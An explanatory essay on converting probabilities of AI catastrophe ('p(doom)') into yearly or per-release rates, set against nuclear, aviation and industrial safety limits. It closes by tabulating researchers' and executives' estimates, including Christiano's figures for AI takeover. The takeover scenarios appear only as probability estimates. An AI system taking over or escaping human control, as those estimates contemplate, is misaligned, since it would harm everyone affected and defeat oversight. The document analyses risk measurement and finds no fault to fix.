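# Converting probabilities of AI catastrophe into yearly and per-release risk rates

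## What a probability of doom leaves out and what a yearly limit states

Researchers, executives and forecasters often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. They usually call this estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and often give it as a bare percentage, such as 10%.

Regulators of dangerous industries also put numbers on disaster, but as risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A typical threshold is "no more than one in a million per year". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the British nuclear regulator, which calls a member of the public's risk of death "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per plant-year (one year of one plant running).

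A 10% probability of doom can be compared with a regulator's yearly limit of one in a million only if we know what period the 10% covers and what it assumes. It is 100,000 times the limit if it covers a single year, about 10,000 times if it covers ten years, and about 1,000 times if it covers a century. If it covers the whole of the future, or assumes that somebody builds a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet, it may not be comparable with the limit at all.

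This matters because thresholds are meant to settle decisions. In other industries, according to Koessler and colleagues, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. For AI, the decisions are whether to start a large training run and whether to release a model. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and the text they signed lets them define those thresholds using risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates should inform decisions but not determine them alone, because nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. Even in that role, an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand because someone mixed up the units could tip the decision either way.

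### King's complaint

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed some of the things people mean by the term:

- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years
- the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work), given that it arrives
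- the same, but given superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person
- "Like 10 other things"

King added in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term to mean the probability that AI *ever* kills us, and that many people also use it for dangers such as nuclear war and climate change.

These are different quantities, and a question that divides people on one may have no bearing on another. King's examples of such questions are whether large language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align with human aims. Someone who doubts that large language models can become AGI could consistently give a very low probability of doom for the next ten years and a high one for the next two hundred.

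King labelled the post as speculation informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, so the list doesn't measure how common each meaning is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) similarly suspects that some of the wide disagreement among experts may be due to imprecise terminology rather than different views. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that speakers may mean different things by the term, but defends it as a way to open a conversation, which should then move on to reasons and models. That seems fair for a conversation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare the number with a limit, because that comparison relies on the number alone.

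### Four missing parts

Written out in full, the British nuclear limit specifies an event and its severity (the death of a member of the public). It also specifies a reference period, the span of time within which the event must happen for the number to apply (a year), and an exposure unit, which is whatever the risk is counted per (one plant, running for that year). Finally, it assumes a conditioning event, which is that the plant exists and operates. The short form, "one in a million per year", states only the period, but the regulation supplies the rest. When a researcher tells a reporter "There's a 10% chance of AI doom", no regulation supplies the missing details.

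**The event.** "Doom" could mean that everyone dies, or that people permanently lose control over their future but go on living, perhaps comfortably. A commenter under King's post used an imagined exchange to show how much this ambiguity can mislead. Alice and Bob both think that humanity will very probably lose control, and neither worries much about AI killing everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom and says 90%, while Bob counts only killing and says 5%. Each now thinks the other is badly wrong, although they hold nearly the same view of the future. Another commenter asked whether the number should include doom from causes other than AI, since "doom" can also be read that way if the speaker doesn't specify AI.

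**The reference period.** A 10% probability averages about 2% a year over five years, the shortest period in King's two dated meanings, and about 0.05% a year over 200 years, the longest. The choice of period alone changes the yearly rate by a factor of forty. If the researcher means "ever", there is no yearly figure because there is no period to divide by.

The **exposure unit** can differ from the reference period, even though a "per year" limit makes them look the same. US aviation guidance, for example, allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, so an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year has a yearly allowance of about three in a million. The researcher's 10% could be a total for all AI development worldwide, for one company, or for one model. If the whole industry carries a 1% risk per year and releases 20 major models in that time (an invented figure), the average risk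 is about 0.05% per release. Koessler and colleagues illustrate a release decision with a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. The unit is one release, but the period is unclear, since the increase could apply to the first year or to as long as anyone uses the system.

**The conditioning event.** The researcher may mean 10% overall, or 10% *if* somebody builds superintelligence. If the researcher also thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it in the period, and no danger otherwise, then a 10% conditional probability is 5% overall, and 10% overall is a 20% conditional probability. The same distinction matters in nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its 2013 glossary of risk terms, classes an event at a plant as an accident "precursor" if it has more than a one-in-a-million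 probability of leading to substantial damage to the reactor fuel. That probability assumes the event has already happened, so it can't be compared with a yearly limit of one in a million without knowing how often such events occur.

The table gives the risk under some readings of the researcher's sentence, averaged over the period. The last column treats the limit as a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given person dies. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens.

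| What "10%" means | Average chance of extinction per year | Multiple of one in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| AI kills everyone by 2100 | about 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| People lose control within ten years, and in one such case out of ten everyone dies in that time | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| AI kills everyone within ten years if somebody builds superintelligence, which has an even chance of happening | about 0.5% | about 5,000 |
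| AI kills everyone at some time | none | none |

All four rows with a yearly figure are far above the limit, so a 10% estimate is incompatible with one in a million per year on any of the dated readings. But the size of the gap varies tenfold among these rows, and a smaller probability or a longer period could bring an estimate close enough to a limit that the choice of reading determines whether it exceeds the limit.

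### Probabilities and rates

A probability of doom and a yearly limit are also different kinds of number. A probability is a number between 0 and 1, without a unit, that applies to a stated period. A yearly limit is a rate, which is a number *per* something, such as deaths per year or failures per flight-hour. A rate can be larger than 1, as when six buses come per hour.

Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, say that anyone who reports a risk must always give its time period. They also distinguish a probability, whose denominator is the number of people, from a rate, whose denominator is person-time, the total time those people spent at risk. If 100 of 1,000 people die over ten years, the probability of death is 10% in ten years. To calculate the rate, the 900 survivors contribute 9,000 person-years, and the 100 who died contribute about 500 if their deaths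 were evenly spread. The rate is therefore 100 deaths in about 9,500 person-years, or a little over 1 per 100 person-years.

Even people who work with probabilities and rates professionally confuse the two. In a dispute over whether pesticides stop honeybees from finding their way home, one side used a unit of individuals per day for the share of bees that failed to return, and relied on that unit to justify combining the figure with other measures of mortality. The reply, *Assessing homing failure in honeybees exposed to pesticides*, points out that this share has no unit, because it is the number of bees lost divided by the number released. It also admits that the original study made the same mistake in one place.

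Dividing a probability of AI catastrophe by a yearly risk limit gives a length of time, not the number of times the risk exceeds the limit. Ten per cent divided by one in a million per year is 100,000 years, which is roughly how long an activity could run exactly at the limit before its accumulated chance of disaster reached 10%. The same limit can be written as one in 10,000 per century, and dividing by that gives 1,000 centuries. Dividing by the equivalent monthly limit gives 1.2 million months. Someone who drops the units could therefore conclude that the same estimate exceeds the same limit by a factor of 1,000, 100,000 or 1.2 million, depending on the unit of time used.

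Turning the probability into a rate before dividing fixes this. The example from here on is a 10% chance of AI-caused extinction within ten years. If the risk falls evenly over the ten years, that is about 1% a year. Dividing 1% a year by the limit of one in a million a year gives 10,000. The time units cancel, so the result would be the same if both rates were given per month or per century.

### Hazard rates, state risks and step risks

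More exactly, "evenly" means at a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, defines it for systems that cannot be repaired: the hazard rate multiplied by a short stretch of time is approximately the chance that a system still working at the start of that stretch fails before the end of it. For example, if 1,000 light bulbs have a constant hazard rate of 1% a month, about 10 burn out in the first month and slightly fewer in each later month, because fewer are left to fail. The risk to each working bulb stays the same. A definition for systems that cannot be repaired suits human extinction, which can happen only once.

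A hazard rate can change over time. The NRC glossary describes components whose failure rate falls during an early burn-in, levels off, and rises again as they wear out. So "about 1% a year" for the running example assumes a constant rate, an assumption the speaker may not share.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. For instance, the longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Asteroid strikes are state risks, and so, in Bostrom's view, is nuclear war as long as countries have no common authority over them. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends when the transition is over. Its size usually has no simple relation to how long the transition takes. Running across a minefield twice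 as fast, for example, does not halve the danger.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a more ordinary example of both. A patient with severe heart disease faces a state risk, a small daily chance of death that adds up for as long as the disease goes untreated. Bypass surgery carries a step risk, which is much larger but comes all at once. A monthly rate makes sense for the untreated disease, but it would make sense for the surgery only if the patient planned to have an operation every month.

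Whether AI poses a state risk or a step risk is debatable. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Bostrom wrote more cautiously in 2014 that creating superintelligence *might* be a step risk if the takeoff was fast, meaning that AI climbed very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the climb took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single moment to keep the model simple, but he acknowledges that it may really be a series of gradual advances and deployments.

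In the running example, this distinction changes what the yearly figure means. If AI is a state risk with a steady hazard, the risk is 1% in each of the ten years. If it is a step risk, and the speaker expects the step to fall within the decade, nearly all of the 10% might fall in one year, with almost none in the other nine. The average is still 1% a year, but in the year of the step the risk would be about 100,000 times a limit of one in a million per year. Mistakenly dividing a ten-year probability by a yearly rate gave the same multiple, but here both figures are for one year.

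## Safety limits in nuclear power, aviation and other fields, in their own units

The British limit of one in a million per year is the lower end of a scale. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the scale and divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. A tolerable risk lies between the two, and people put up with it for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

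HSE gives figures for the boundaries in terms of individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills one given person:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year, a risk to workers is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.
- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, a risk is unacceptable if it falls on members of the public for the wider good of society.
- Below 1 in a million a year, a risk is broadly acceptable for workers and public alike.

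A risk to the public can therefore be almost 100 times higher than one in a million and still be tolerable. The running example of about 1% a year is 10,000 times the lower boundary and 100 times the upper boundary for the public. Anyone who compares a probability of doom with a British limit needs to specify which limit they mean.

HSE chose the lower boundary because it is tiny compared with the risks people already live with, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime. HSE puts the risk from electricity at around 1 in a million. Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

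HSE calls these figures guidelines and does not apply them mechanically. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from using gas at home was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is below the lower boundary. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping safety checks, which put their tenants at above-average risk. HSE says it is moving the framework to new web pages and does not intend to change its principles (HSE, 2025).

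*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the same numbers. It sets the levels for a person's risk of death from radiation accidents at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, but Koessler and colleagues give the nuclear limits per plant-year. A limit of 1 in a million per plant-year would allow a total risk of 4 in a million a year for someone who lives beside four plants.

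ONR also wants operators to compare these levels with best estimates of risk, because the framework drew on data from real industries. A deliberately pessimistic estimate would make a plant look worse against the limits than it is. A probability of doom that the speaker meant as an upper bound would overstate the risk from AI in the same way.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk does not reflect how many people die together. Suppose a nuclear accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 30,000 would kill all 1,000 residents of a town. Each resident's risk is 1 in 30,000 a year, which is within the tolerable region. But losing a whole town is different from 1,000 separate deaths, and regulators set separate limits on societal risk, the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people.

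HSE regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical works at one location, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It doesn't cap the national total, so if a country had 100 such activities, each exactly at the limit, an accident of this size would happen about once every 50 years on average.

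HSE developed this limit with frequency-number (F-N) curves. To draw one, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at a site and estimates how often each would occur. The curve plots F, the combined frequency of all accidents that would kill N or more people, against N.

For example, suppose a chemical works has three possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. Another would kill 60 (1 in 10,000 per year), and the worst would kill 200 (1 in 50,000 per year). To find the point on the curve for N = 50, the analyst leaves out the accident that kills 10 and adds the other two frequencies:

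0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00012 per year, or about 1 in 8,300

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is 0.0002 per year, so the site passes at this point.

The limit came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In an earlier document on nuclear power, HSE similarly wrote that not all other industries have precisely the same limits as nuclear power, because hazards differ and people may accept some more readily than others.

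ONR's draft sets a stricter limit for nuclear sites. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 per year for all accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, counting both immediate deaths and later deaths from radiation. Below 1 in 10 million per year, inspectors would not press for further improvements. The imaginary accident that destroys a town is about three times as frequent as the upper limit allows, so it fails the societal limit although it passes the individual one.

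An individual limit applies the same threshold to extinction as to a hazard that threatens one person. A yearly extinction risk of just under one in a million would therefore count as broadly acceptable, although in a population of eight billion it amounts to nearly 8,000 expected deaths a year. That risk is also about ten times the level at which ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements to a site that could kill 100 people.

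So one in a million per year is a lenient standard for extinction. The running example of 1% a year is 1,000 times ONR's upper societal level and 100,000 times its lower one.

One way to extend a societal limit to the death of everyone is to keep the expected deaths per year constant, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. HSE's limit allows 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, which is 0.01 expected deaths a year. For eight billion deaths, the same rule gives about 1 in 800 billion per year. The support for this figure is weak, because HSE's limit was a judgement about people living near some installations on the Thames, not about the whole species. HSE also believes that society finds some risks unacceptable at any frequency because their consequences would be too extreme.

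### Short periods of high risk

A yearly average can hide the risk of a single step. Nuclear operators face a smaller version of this problem when they make an unusual repair or break open a sealed structure to dismantle it.

Suppose a repair lasts one week and exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. The risk is 1 in 200,000 a year if it is averaged over ten years, and 1 in 20,000 if it is counted in the year of the repair, which is still within the tolerable region. If the risk continued at the same rate for a whole year, it would be about 1 in 400, or 26 times the limit for the public.

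ONR accepts such periods if the operator assesses and justifies them properly. Under the draft, the justification should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer time, or solely on the period being short. Inspectors should also be wary of an operator who keeps extending the period because the work isn't finished. By the same reasoning, a low average risk over the century would not be enough to justify a dangerous transition to superintelligence expected within the decade.

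### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US aviation limit is set per flight-hour instead of per year, and it applies to individual failures of an aircraft's systems, not to all fatal accidents. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (August 2024), which replaced a 1988 version, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. A failure condition is a problem with the aircraft's systems, such as losing all power to the flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

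The number dates from the 1960s, when British aviation officials were writing safety standards for Concorde. They reached it in three steps:

1. They put the chance of a severe accident, from any cause, at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that about a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. The chance of a severe accident from systems should therefore be below one in 10 million per flight-hour.
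3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical. The officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which was one in a billion per flight-hour.

One in a billion per flight hour is the allowance for one of an assumed hundred failure conditions. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the yearly allowance is 3 in a million for one condition and about 3 in 10,000 for all hundred. At the accident rate that the officials started from, the aircraft's yearly risk of a severe accident from all causes would be about 3 in 1,000. Quoting one in a billion as the acceptable risk of flying therefore understates the officials' own figure by a factor of a thousand.

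The total also depends on how many catastrophic failure conditions are listed. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would produce one severe accident per million flight-hours, the same as the original figure for all causes.

The FAA says that these values are not goals for the accident rate and that meeting them does not prove a design is safe. The design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The circular is voluntary guidance. The regulation behind it states the limit in words rather than numbers, requiring a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type.

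Even within aviation, the hour is not always the right unit, because some failures matter only during one phase of a flight. For these failures, the FAA tells manufacturers to calculate the risk per flight and divide by one hour, whatever the flight's length. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make a landing system look safer by assuming longer flights. Suppose a failure that matters only at landing has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening on each flight, and the average flight lasts ten hours. Under the FAA's rule, the risk is 1 in 100 million per flight-hour, which is ten times the limit, whereas dividing by ten hours would give 1 in a billion and meet the limit.

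Applying an hourly limit to AI would raise another problem because many copies of one model can run at once. If a company ran a million copies (an invented figure), they would accumulate a billion operating hours in about six weeks, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one every six weeks. For a single aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, the same limit allows one about every 330,000 years.

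### Failures per demand and failures per hour

For safety equipment that rarely has to act, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment fails when needed. An emergency valve at a chemical plant, for example, may stay open for years, and a fault in it does no harm until something else goes wrong and the valve has to close. A control system that works all the time can cause an accident at any moment, so engineers use a failure rate per hour instead.

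IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits the probability of failure per use for systems that are used rarely, and the rate of failure per hour for systems that are used often or continuously. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, puts the dividing line at one use per year. The standard grades systems into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. In the table below, the per-use and hourly limits come from the post, and the yearly limits are the hourly limits multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year.

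| Level | Used once a year or less: chance of failure per demand | Used more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly limit over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 110 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 11,000 |

The two scales give nearly the same yearly risk at one demand per year, but they differ at other demand rates. If a plant needs a level 2 valve only once in 20 years, and the valve has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the yearly chance that it is needed and fails is 1 in 2,000. If a car's brakes had the same chance of failing each time they were used, and the driver used them 100 times a day, they would fail about once a day.

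A probability of doom that assumes superintelligence is similar to a failure rate per demand, because the yearly risk also depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive each year. Similarly, if an AI safeguard such as a filter misses 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, the yearly number of misses depends on how many such requests people make.

### Limits per lifetime, per structure and per launch

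The next table lists limits from other fields, which use still more units. These limits also come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which gives both yearly and longer-term figures for bridges and buildings. The other yearly figures assume a 70-year lifetime and 50 launches a year that all expose the same person.

| Limit | As stated | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a US bridge | about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life | about 1 in 320,000 |
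| Failure of a European home or office building | about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years | about 1 in 780,000 |
| Harm from carcinogenic air pollutants, US general public | 1 in a million over a lifetime | about 1 in 70 million |
| The same, for people living near the plant | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | about 1 in 700,000 |
| Harm from a US space launch, most endangered member of the public | 1 in a million per launch | about 1 in 20,000 |

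Two of the stated limits are one in a million, one per lifetime and the other per launch. On these assumptions, the yearly risks differ by a factor of 3,500. The limits also cover different events. A bridge can fail without killing anyone, so its yearly figure is not an individual risk of death and is not directly comparable with HSE's.

The launch limit is the closest precedent in this section for a limit on each AI model release, because it applies to a deliberate act. US rules also set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public as a whole. Neither limit caps the number of launches, so the yearly risk can grow even if every launch complies.

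The post gives the US reactor limits as 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per year for a large release of radioactive material. These figures come from a goal that a plant should add less than 0.1% to the risks of death that people already face. Analysts converted that percentage into absolute numbers using American death rates from the 1980s, and nobody has updated the baseline since.

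### Acts that could destroy everything

A few scientists have proposed limits for global disasters. Arthur Compton directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory when physicists were considering whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million.

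Compton's limit has no time period because it applied to a step risk, a single danger that the first test would largely settle. It would become a yearly limit of three in a million only if people took a new risk of that size every year.

The physicist Adrian Kent proposed a far lower figure in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). Some people had worried that a new particle collider in New York State might create a form of matter that would consume the planet. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million and thought this reassuring. Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths.

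Kent noted that a limit of one in a million billion per year would be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, and that a lower limit would be defensible if future generations were counted too. The first limit is a billion times stricter than HSE's limit of one in a million per year. Both are yearly limits, but they differ because Kent counts the expected deaths of everyone, while HSE counts the risk to one person.

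### What proposals for AI specify

Writers on AI governance often cite the nuclear and aviation limits, but the main proposals don't set an equivalent limit for AI. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The template doesn't specify a period for that increase. A rise of one percentage point in the first year after release is ten times as large, per year, as the same rise spread over ten years.

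Their biological-weapon example, a 0.01% increase in risk, can also be read in two ways. If the risk was 1% before the release, an increase of 0.01 percentage points raises it to 1.01%. A relative increase of 0.01% raises it only to 1.0001%, so the added risk is a hundred times smaller. In both examples, the limit applies to the risk that one system adds, whereas a probability of doom usually describes the total risk.

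Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which a company can test for directly. The company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how particular abilities in an AI system could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the acceptable amount. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures a plant needs. The company would still have to choose a period and an exposure unit for its risk model, but only once, and outsiders could check the choice if the company published it.

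At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account cites the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour as a precedent, but doesn't mention that the limit applies to each failure condition. Some participants doubted that they could set similar limits for AI, because the systems keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and one system has many uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

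That is a good objection as far as setting a limit goes. The Concorde officials also based their limit on a rough accident rate and an assumed list of a hundred failures. But they at least had an accident rate to start from, whereas AI has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate one. According to the OECD's account, which proposes no number or unit, participants found it hard to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues' method depends on that step.

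*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems and deliberately offers no specific solutions, so it does not propose a yearly limit either. It does describe the decisions that would have to determine the units of such a limit. Before deciding how much risk is acceptable, an organisation has to settle what the system is, where its boundaries lie, and who will use it and how. This includes the ways that other people build on a model after its release, and uses that its developer never intended.

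Those decisions would determine the exposure unit. A limit for "one system" could cover a single running copy, every copy that one company operates, or every product that anyone builds on the model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has gone further than these proposals by putting a number on the acceptable risk of extinction. A limit on extinction risk avoids some of the difficulty because it can cover all AI development at once. But a regulator would then have to divide the allowed risk among companies and models, much as the Concorde officials divided theirs among a hundred possible failures.

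## What researchers and executives have said, and what they left unstated

The running example, a 10% chance of AI-caused extinction within ten years, is close to a figure given in September 2026 by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger said Coxon was right and, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026), put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the same number and period, and quotes part of his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

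Hubinger specified an event and a reference period. Most other well-known personal estimates lack at least one of these.

### Eight estimates by seven people

*AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in October 2023 that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10% and 25%. By September 2025 he was giving "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". The later wording is vaguer, since things could go really, really badly without anyone dying. Neither statement gives a time period. Coxon later said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and in September 2026 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Could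 AI kill humans?* (2026). That partial agreement doesn't show what period Amodei's 25% covers.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, estimates the risk at 10% to 20%. Axios reports this as the chance that AI causes human extinction and gives no time period, while Fortune (2026) gives a period of three decades. At the Abundance Summit, Elon Musk estimated the risk of AI ending humanity at "about 10% or 20% or something like that", as quoted in TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said in 2023 that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in the collection *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

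Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in the Time essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving added that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

In a September 2026 essay for The Guardian, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. In October, at a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he gave one in three as the chance of a different event, AI killing humanity within ten years. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* describes both statements and notes that the passage in the essay had no time horizon.

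| Speaker and figure | Event | Reference period | Conditioning event | Exposure unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% | Stated: AI kills all humans | Stated: ten years | Unclear: reports differ | Missing |
| Amodei, 2025: 25% | Vague: things go "really, really badly" | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Hinton, 2026: 10% to 20% | Stated: human extinction | Only in Fortune: three decades | Missing | Missing |
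| Musk: 10% or 20% | Stated: AI ends humanity | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Bengio, 2023: about 20% | Vague: "catastrophic" | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Irving, 2026: about 50% | Stated: "we all die" | Missing | Unclear: superintelligence is the cause, but perhaps not an assumption | Missing |
| Turner, September 2026: one in three | Stated: AI takeover | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Turner, October 2026: one in three | Stated: AI kills humanity | Stated: ten years | Missing | Missing |

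Irving's wording comes directly from his own essay. News reports and collections of quotations supply the rest, and they sometimes paraphrase.

### Which parts are missing

All eight estimates lack an exposure unit. This omission matters least, because an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone naturally covers all AI development worldwide.

None of the speakers clearly specifies a conditioning event either. Irving attributes the deaths to superintelligent AI, so the 50% could be the overall chance or the chance if somebody builds such an AI, in which case the overall risk would be lower.

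Hubinger's 10% estimate may assume a lack of safeguards. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Reuters and Axios don't mention this condition. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's reassurance that Anthropic is "trying its best", but this doesn't make clear whether the 10% already accounts for those efforts.

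Five of the eight estimates don't specify the period they cover, and this omission does the most to hinder comparison with a yearly limit. Irving's essay mentions two to ten years, but that is when people's actions will decide the outcome, and the deaths could come later. A reader who mistook that range for the period the estimate covers would calculate a yearly risk of about 29% for two years, or 7% for ten. If Irving meant that everyone might die at some time in the next 50 years, the average would be about 1.4% a year.

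Only Hubinger's estimate and Turner's October estimate have both a clear event and a period in the speaker's own statement. They are therefore the only two that a reader can turn into an average yearly risk without adding an assumption, provided that Hubinger's figure has no hidden condition:

- Hubinger's "over 10%" in ten years averages at least about 1% a year.
- Turner's one in three in ten years averages about 4% a year, because ten years at 4% a year add up to a total risk of about one in three.

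These are 10,000 and 40,000 times a limit of one in a million per year.

Hinton's figure converts to about 0.35% to 0.7% a year over the three decades given by Fortune. Musk's can't be converted without a time period. Amodei's and Bengio's require both a time period and a definition of the event, so any yearly figure for them would depend mostly on the reader's own assumptions.

Turner's two statements show why it also matters which event a probability refers to. If both are exact, nearly every takeover must lead to everyone's death, and within ten years. Turner may believe that, or he may have changed his mind between September and October. Or he may use "one in three" to express a general level of worry about whichever event is under discussion. EconoTimes cites a report that Turner called the October figure an intuitive judgement based on experience in AI safety rather than on a formal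 model.

### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, avoided much of this ambiguity in 2023 by publishing several probabilities instead of one. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he replied that the question has many versions with different answers. Two distinctions in particular had caused confusion, one between dying and having a bad future, and the other between disasters that AI systems cause by taking over and disasters that happen in other ways once powerful AI exists.

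The table includes figures that Christiano added in response to readers' questions. The ten-year periods begin when someone builds powerful AI, which he defined as powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Efforts to prevent a takeover | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | Realistic | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including by smarter AI that those systems build later | Realistic | 22% |
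| Most humans die within ten years because of a takeover | Realistic | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years, because of a takeover or otherwise | Realistic | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years, in any way | Realistic | 46% |
| AI systems that people build take over | None | About 50% |
| Any AI takeover, if nothing else goes wrong first | None, indefinitely | Perhaps 80% to 90% |

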